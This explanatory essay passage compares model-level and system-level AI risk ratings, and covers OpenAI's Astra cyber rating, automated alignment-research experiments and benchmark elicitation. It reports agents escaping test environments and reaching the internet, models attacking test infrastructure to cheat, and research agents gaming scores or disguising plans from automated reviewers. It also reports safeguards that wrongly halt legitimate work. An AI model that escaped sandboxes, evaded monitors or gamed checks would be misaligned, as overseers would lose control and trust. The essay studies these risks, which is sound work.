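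OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also try training the model further. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests from the public can therefore still be rated High.

Even so, the thresholds cover more than the weights, including tools, the user's skill and what the user could have done without the model. For novices, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with those tools, 15% could do it with AI models already available, and 16% could do it with a new model. The new model's success rate is eleven percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only one point above that of existing models. OpenAI allows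 itself to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparable model without them, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

### The case for rating the model

A model can lose its safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this, and the developer can't take them back. A rating based on the model's worst-case ability is still relevant once the safeguards are gone.

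Such a rating can also save a lot of work. If a model couldn't help cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, the developer doesn't need to predict every way people might use it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had relied on this reasoning until then, because even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks.

A strong enough model can also weaken the safeguards around it, so safeguards that contain a weaker model may not contain a stronger one. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to carry out long cyberattacks by itself might get past isolation and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

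There is also a practical argument for assessing the model itself. A regulator can test a model before its release but can't watch everything that customers later do with it. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### The case for judging the system

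The best-known argument for the other view is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. They observe that the text of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse many honest requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

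They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Much of the help a person would need is ordinary biology, and the person would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. They criticise an early OpenAI study that compared people looking for information with a language model to people using only the internet, because finding information is only a small part of making a weapon. A better test would have novices do laboratory work, some with AI and some without. OpenAI's framework lists laboratory studies among the in-depth tests that can check an initial rating.

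Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the surroundings where they operate. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. If they ignored the roads, they would have to assume the worst road in the world, and the car would probably fail the assessment.

Even alignment can make a model safer in one setting and more dangerous in another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that alignment makes a very capable AI less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize power with it, since an AI that ignored its users' intentions would be a poor tool for a dictator. They think some alignment methods could avoid this tradeoff, but many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.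 If they are right, we can't tell whether making a model more obedient reduces P, the chance of catastrophe, without knowing whom it will obey.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They accept that a model should simply refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to any blanket rule, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting around it.

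The phishing example is also less useful for judging the abilities in OpenAI's Critical category. Email scanners already existed when language models learned to write phishing emails, but nobody has a patch ready for a software flaw that only an AI has found. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that estimated that open models added little cyber risk, but that work assessed the models of the time. Their own method of comparing each new model with what attackers already have could produce a very different result for a model that finds such flaws by itself.

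### One model in four deployments

The invented numbers below illustrate the disagreement for a single model with very strong cyber skills. "Misuse" is the estimated chance per year that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe, and "unauthorised action" is the chance that the model causes one without anybody asking it to. S is how much access to the model speeds up a group's alignment research.

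| Deployment | Misuse | Unauthorised action | Total, P | Speed-up, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed research use: 50 vetted staff, no internet | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 2 |
| Internal agents with access to the company's network | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4 |
| Public product that refuses dangerous requests | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3 |
| Open weights | 6% | 2% | 8% | 4 |

A model-level rating is the same in every row. But if k is 2 and r is 1%, the sealed model and the public product are in the band, while the internal agents and the open weights are not. The internal agents have far fewer users than the public product, but they fall outside the band because they can reach the company's own systems, which the public's agents can't.

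Better monitoring could change the result. If it stops 80% of the internal agents' unauthorised actions in time, their total falls from 1.3% to 0.34%, well within the limit. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. If the supply of computing power is fixed and output is proportional to it, the monitoring would reduce the speed-up from 4 to about 3.3, and the agents would still be useful.

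These figures do not include the risk of theft. Let *q* be the chance that someone steals the sealed model's weights during the year, and suppose a stolen model is as dangerous as an open one. The chance of catastrophe is then (1 − *q*) × 0.12% + *q* × 8%. If *q* is 1%, the total is about 0.2%. If *q* is above about 11%, the sealed model also fails the test, even if the 50 researchers use it carefully.

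Which view is the better guide depends on *q*. When *q* is small, the arrangement around the model largely determines the risk. As *q* grows, the model's worst-case danger matters more, and once the developer publishes the weights, it is the only part of the formula that matters. For a weaker model whose open weights carried only a 0.5% risk, theft could not push the total above 1%, so the model-level test would be enough. The calculation is crude, since a thief might keep the weights secret or be more dangerous than the average downloader.

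A developer that derives its capability threshold from r, as Koessler and colleagues advise, therefore has to account for how secure its weights are. A threshold calculated for a company with good security would be too high for a company whose weights are easy to steal.

### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed the rating, the first time it had placed a model at that level. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

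The rating was based on evidence of what Astra could do at full strength. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account. Some of the published results came from a version with access for specialist defenders, which most users would not get.

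For the release, OpenAI considered both misuse and unauthorised action by the model as routes to harm. It initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High.

The risk at a given refusal rate depends on how many people try to misuse the model. At these rates, 85 of every 1,000 such requests get past Astra's refusals, compared with 410 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If five times as many people tried to misuse Astra, the stronger model, slightly more requests would succeed in total than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and each success could do more harm. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, so these figures don't measure the final risk.

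In one of OpenAI's tests for unauthorised action, the model rated Critical was less dangerous than the one rated High. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High and run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can do well on one test of this kind and badly on another. The result is also weak evidence about how dangerous Astra would be if its weights were stolen, since a thief could train the restraint away.

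Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A group would want an automated alignment researcher to carry out long-running tasks, so safeguards that make Astra manageable as a public product could also make it less useful for alignment research outside OpenAI.

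Whether the rating moved the upper edge depends on how one reads the framework. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company did delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided what was adequate, and its announcement gave no figure for the remaining risk. Readers therefore know that Astra passed OpenAI's test, but not what value of r the company used.

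### Agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of summer 2026 happened inside the companies, before the models were released. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems, the attack that surprised Cotra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that other leading developers were also under scrutiny after their models escaped safeguards and test environments.

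OpenAI later said its own retrospective tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the attack was possible because the agents were working in a research environment that lacked those safeguards. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as agents that its staff used and the main training runs of its strongest models, and had not monitored every test and training run that used tools.

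A policy focused mainly on release would miss this kind of danger. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber abilities, but it is easy to think of testing a model as a way to measure danger rather than a source of it. Anthropic has a similar boundary in its commitment to check samples of its training data for consistency with the document that describes how Claude should behave. The commitment begins with the company's main models, and Anthropic plans to extend it later to others in high-stakes use, including models it uses only internally for evaluation.

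Supporters of model-level ratings can answer that a weaker model in the same environment would have done no harm. They can also point to an incident after OpenAI improved the environment. In August the company described stronger isolation from the internet, but on 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network's configuration and got limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

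So the table's row for sealed research use may be too optimistic. "No internet" describes what the developer intended, and a model that is good at finding flaws in networks may find one in the network that contains it. The chance of unauthorised action therefore depends on both the model's abilities and the quality of the seal, so assessing it requires rating the model and inspecting the seal.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It no longer relies on isolation alone, and also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. During training, when it knows less about how a model will behave, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, it depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in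 the surrounding system.

How quickly people can intervene also matters. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, but that doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order.

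The number of incidents is in dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This count is an allegation from a lawsuit, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents would rank above a "deviation", the mildest degree on Stix and colleagues' scale.

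### From thresholds to safety cases

If risk depends on the whole system, a developer's safety argument needs to cover the whole system. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains a leading model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft.

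Requiring the documents before training continues means the check happens earlier than it would at a release decision. The requirement would have applied to the model that got internet access on 20 September, because that model was still in training. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of misalignment incidents, so they concern the company as much as the model.

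A safety case is only as good as the developer's understanding of how the model could defeat several safeguards at once. Bowkis and colleagues see the same weakness in safety assessments generally. Suppose a developer argues that isolation fails in 2% of runs, that monitoring misses 10% of those failures, and that staff respond too late to 5% of the failures it catches. If these failures are independent, about one run in 345 ends in an escape that nobody stops in time. But a model that can break through the isolation may also be able to hide from the monitor. If it always hides successfully, the rate rises to one run in 50.

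A system is also much harder for outsiders to check than a model, because they would need to see the monitoring, the training environment and the company's procedures, all of which may change from week to week. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give this kind of access to four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

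At the end of November OpenAI nevertheless proposed new model-level limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they believe that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

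OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is appealing, like any model-level measure, because it doesn't depend on who will use the model or for what. But according to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers at once or reasons for an hour, though it may be able to do much more with the hour.

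The proposal also ultimately depends on the whole system. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests asking mainly whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity would determine when a company had to produce evidence, but the evidence would be about people, monitors and safeguards. Using a crude measure this way is sensible as long as the limit is low enough to be reached before the danger arises.

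### What each definition leaves for alignment research

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement show how much depends on the choice. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every researcher a good engineer would, which resembles the useful assistant that could double a group's output. The framework requires only strong security at that level. Critical includes a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate. An alignment MVP in Carlsmith's sense could be close to Critical.

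Someone who treats Critical as the upper edge would therefore place it just where the expert-level view places the lower edge. The band would be narrow or empty for anyone who needs an alignment MVP, but wide for anyone satisfied with a good assistant. The framework would let a company continue past Critical once it had specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold would mark where the whole system begins to matter most.

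A system-level definition lets a developer allow some uses of a model and forbid others. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first while many Astra training runs and tests waited to move. A limit on the model alone would have stopped the safety and alignment work too. But the safety of this exception depended on the new environments, and the following month a model in training found a way to reach the internet.

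## What experiments show about checking AI research

Restricting a strong model to alignment research is worthwhile only if people can use the research it produces. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents research problems and examined the results closely. The agents did best on problems where people had defined success in advance.

### Reducing failures that benchmarks can measure

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten known alignment failures for up to 48 hours. The agents trained a small open model and shared their results, so each could build on the others' methods.

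The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks. A held-out benchmark, which they never saw, tested for the same failure in a different setting. For example, one of the ten failures is obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and the held-out benchmark for it tested a model that was using tools. Chen and colleagues used three more benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, to reject methods that made a model safer by making it less capable.

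The score on each hill-climbing benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

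Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger. Almost all the failures also became less severe in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

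The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so people checked the benchmarks instead. Before admitting a benchmark, they inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. With four to six benchmarks per failure, that is roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, however many methods the agents try. Checking therefore limits the speed-up for this kind of work much less than if people had to read every result. However, a flaw in a benchmark affects every method the agents developed with it.

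### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, but couldn't test and revise them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. However, the agents' best method beat the best human idea by only 20%.

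The comparison favours the agents, which got a score after every attempt. Their result is also the best of about 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. On three of the seven failures, the human ideas were also weak competition, because none of them both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

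Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour, rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. People may not need to suggest where to start, because the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 further runs where they began with a human idea.

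### Cheating and weak checks

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 runs, and excluded 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method.

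The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but later models may not do so.

The capability check was also fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed this check because the test was too small to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. A developer who used one of these methods might get a more honest model that was noticeably worse at following instructions.

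In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This resembles one link in the chain Bowkis and colleagues describe, where each AI helps align a stronger one. But the 65% was measured in a Petri audit, and the agent had been trying to improve the model's Petri results, so it is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models, whose agents had worked only on other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

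The main limit, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that people could decide in advance how to measure success. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Agents could then test far fewer methods than with half-hour training runs, and alignment research might fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

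### An earlier experiment on supervising stronger models

The experiment follows one from April 2026 on a problem closer to supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

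The measure of success came from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered three quarters of the difference, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best method made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also cautions that the problem was "unusually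 well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective score.

The agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. Others noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. Some shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so a good result on unfamiliar data doesn't prove that a method works for the intended reason.

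The researchers caught these cases and disqualified them. They also reported that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This result supports the view of Leike, one of the researchers, that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least when there is a score to start from. The researchers expect designing good evaluations to become the bottleneck.

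### Open-ended research questions

Much research has no score that an agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data is too different for a model that analyses tables to handle. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

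They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and started with hypotheses much like the authors'. But they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

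The reviewers could tell that this research was bad, so the immediate obstacle was its quality, not the difficulty of checking it. However, they had spent months on the same questions, and a developer who sets agents to work on new questions will rarely have reviewers this well prepared. Kirgis and colleagues also say that grading in this depth takes days. The reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models might do better.

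### Whether AI can review the work

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. One reviewer, another AI agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the research.

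This could mean that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to filter out bad work or to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses an automated reviewer to compare AI-written papers with human ones. The reviewer gave 39 papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average score of 5.45. Human papers submitted to a leading conference averaged 5.34 if they had been rejected and 5.59 if they had been accepted. By these scores, the agent's papers were about as good as a typical human submission. But the reviewer separates good and bad papers too weakly to be a good guide to which ones to trust. Its average scores for accepted and rejected human papers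 differed by only 0.25, while the scores of Claude Code's papers had a standard deviation of 0.70.

Human review is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which two committees at the same conference reached different acceptance decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers.

### What happens to review when output rises

Even good reviewers may not have time to read everything. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Active developers submitted an average of 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and He and colleagues attribute the rest of the rise to changes across the company. They regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average because the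 company was unusually well placed to benefit, with no limits on AI use.

The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the human-reviewed shares to a company that starts with 1,000 changes a month.

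| Changes a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | about 2,110 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 390 | about 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | about 990 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. Many of the reviews people did were approvals without a comment.

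He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes, and AI-written changes didn't seem to lead to extra bug fixes. These measures are coarse, though, and would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain.

The pressure on reviewers probably applies to alignment research too, since a group that triples its output will also struggle to read it all. The reassuring result on quality is less likely to apply. Tests or customer complaints often reveal broken software, and developers can usually undo the change, but they may not get the chance to notice and correct a mistaken safety assessment.

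Reviewers may also lose some of the understanding they need. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

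The proposed remedy is an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The audit would show whether anyone still understood the research, but people can understand an experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Whether debate helps weaker judges

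Researchers have also tested whether a debate between two AIs can help a weaker judge evaluate claims the judge could not assess alone. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI. They use questions with known answers so they can measure how often the judge is right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged controversial factual claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. The improvement was greatest, at 15.2%, among people with mainstream beliefs. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, while human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

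*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with less encouraging results, in which several ways of helping human judges brought no overall advantage. Earlier experiments had found that debate beat consultancy, but their consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time. A harder comparison is with "open consultancy", in which a person asks a strong model for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* identified no published test in which human judges did better with any other form of help than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

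In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time, so people who always trust it are too. They are right 60% of the time with a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time, and 80% of the time with a debate. Debate therefore improves accuracy by 20 percentage points over the consultant, but people would be right more often if they always trusted the model. If the model might be scheming, however, its usual accuracy is less reassuring, because it could deliberately give a wrong answer when the stakes are high. In that case, whether debate beats a sometimes dishonest consultant is the more relevant test.

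The evidence on weaker AI judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped them decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries, which took account of what the judges believed beforehand. Debate led people to correct their judgements, but the weaker AI models did not correct theirs. Both results could be right, because the two experiments used debate for different purposes. The weaker models' failure still matters for automated alignment, where developers may want one generation of AI to judge the work of a stronger one.

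Any benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes 2025 experiments on four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill between the judge and the stronger AI, but all four became less successful as the stronger AI improved.

None of these experiments shows that debate helps people judge an alignment research project or an overall safety assessment, where there are no known correct answers to check against. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

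### Which alignment work AI can already speed up

These experiments support different judgements about different kinds of work. They can't show that AI has passed the lower edge for alignment research in general, because they don't measure S, the speed-up of a whole research group.

| Kind of alignment work | Evidence | Has AI passed the lower edge? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing failures that good benchmarks measure | Agents' methods passed new tests on small models | Yes for small models, with early evidence for production models |
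| Building and running experiments | Agents did all the engineering for two research projects | Probably, if people choose the experiments |
| Answering open-ended research questions | Experts rejected both papers | Not with the models tested |
| Reviewing alignment research | AI reviewers found real flaws, but may reject good work too | Unclear |
| Choosing what to measure and making an overall safety assessment | No direct test | Untested |

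Passing the lower edge for one kind of work may speed up a group only slightly. If reducing measurable failures takes a fifth of a group's time, and agents do all of it instantly, the group works only 1.25 times as fast, which is below even a modest k of 2. The gain would be larger if agents also took over the engineering, but people would still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results meant.

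It is also unclear how well people can check open-ended research once AI agents get better at it. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had faults that experts could see. Better agents may write papers that are convincing whether or not they are right. A harder test would give experts a mix of sound papers and ones with subtle, known errors, without telling them which were which, and measure how many errors they found and how long they took.

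## How elicitation moves both edges

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent, so a different set-up might have produced better papers with the same model. Every test score depends on the prompts, tools and computing time that the testers gave the model, as well as on the model itself, and other people may get better or worse results from it. The score alone therefore can't show whether the model is in the band.

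### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how large the difference can be. An AI gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. It plays through a harness, the software that gives it information and carries out its moves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published results from two harnesses on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

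The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. The two headline scores used different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is about as wide at the same setting.

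| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so extra spending doesn't explain the higher score.

OpenAI had found a likely cause in July, while investigating poor results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Two settings that OpenAI already used in its products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest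 in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, to this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. Even 99.9% doesn't show the limit of Astra's ability, because a test can't measure anything beyond a perfect score.

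### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Researchers have known for years that they can improve a finished model cheaply. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as step-by-step prompting and web access, and estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. For most of the methods, it was more than five times as much, although the estimates relied on other people's experiments and the models are now old.

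The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses methods of this kind when it tests models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. Testers often combine these methods in a scaffold, a program that organises a model's work.

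In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Jason Starace, an independent researcher, measured how much the scaffold matters by giving five models 139 questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked with three scaffolds. In the first and simplest, the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools.

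On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as wrong answers, the change is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

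The strongest of the three Claude models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. One study of this size can't establish a trend, but it gives developers no reason to expect elicitation to matter less as models improve.

### More computing time and more attempts

Testers can also let a model work for longer. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, compared the usual limits with much larger ones. The gains below are averages over six models.

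| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Larger limit, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
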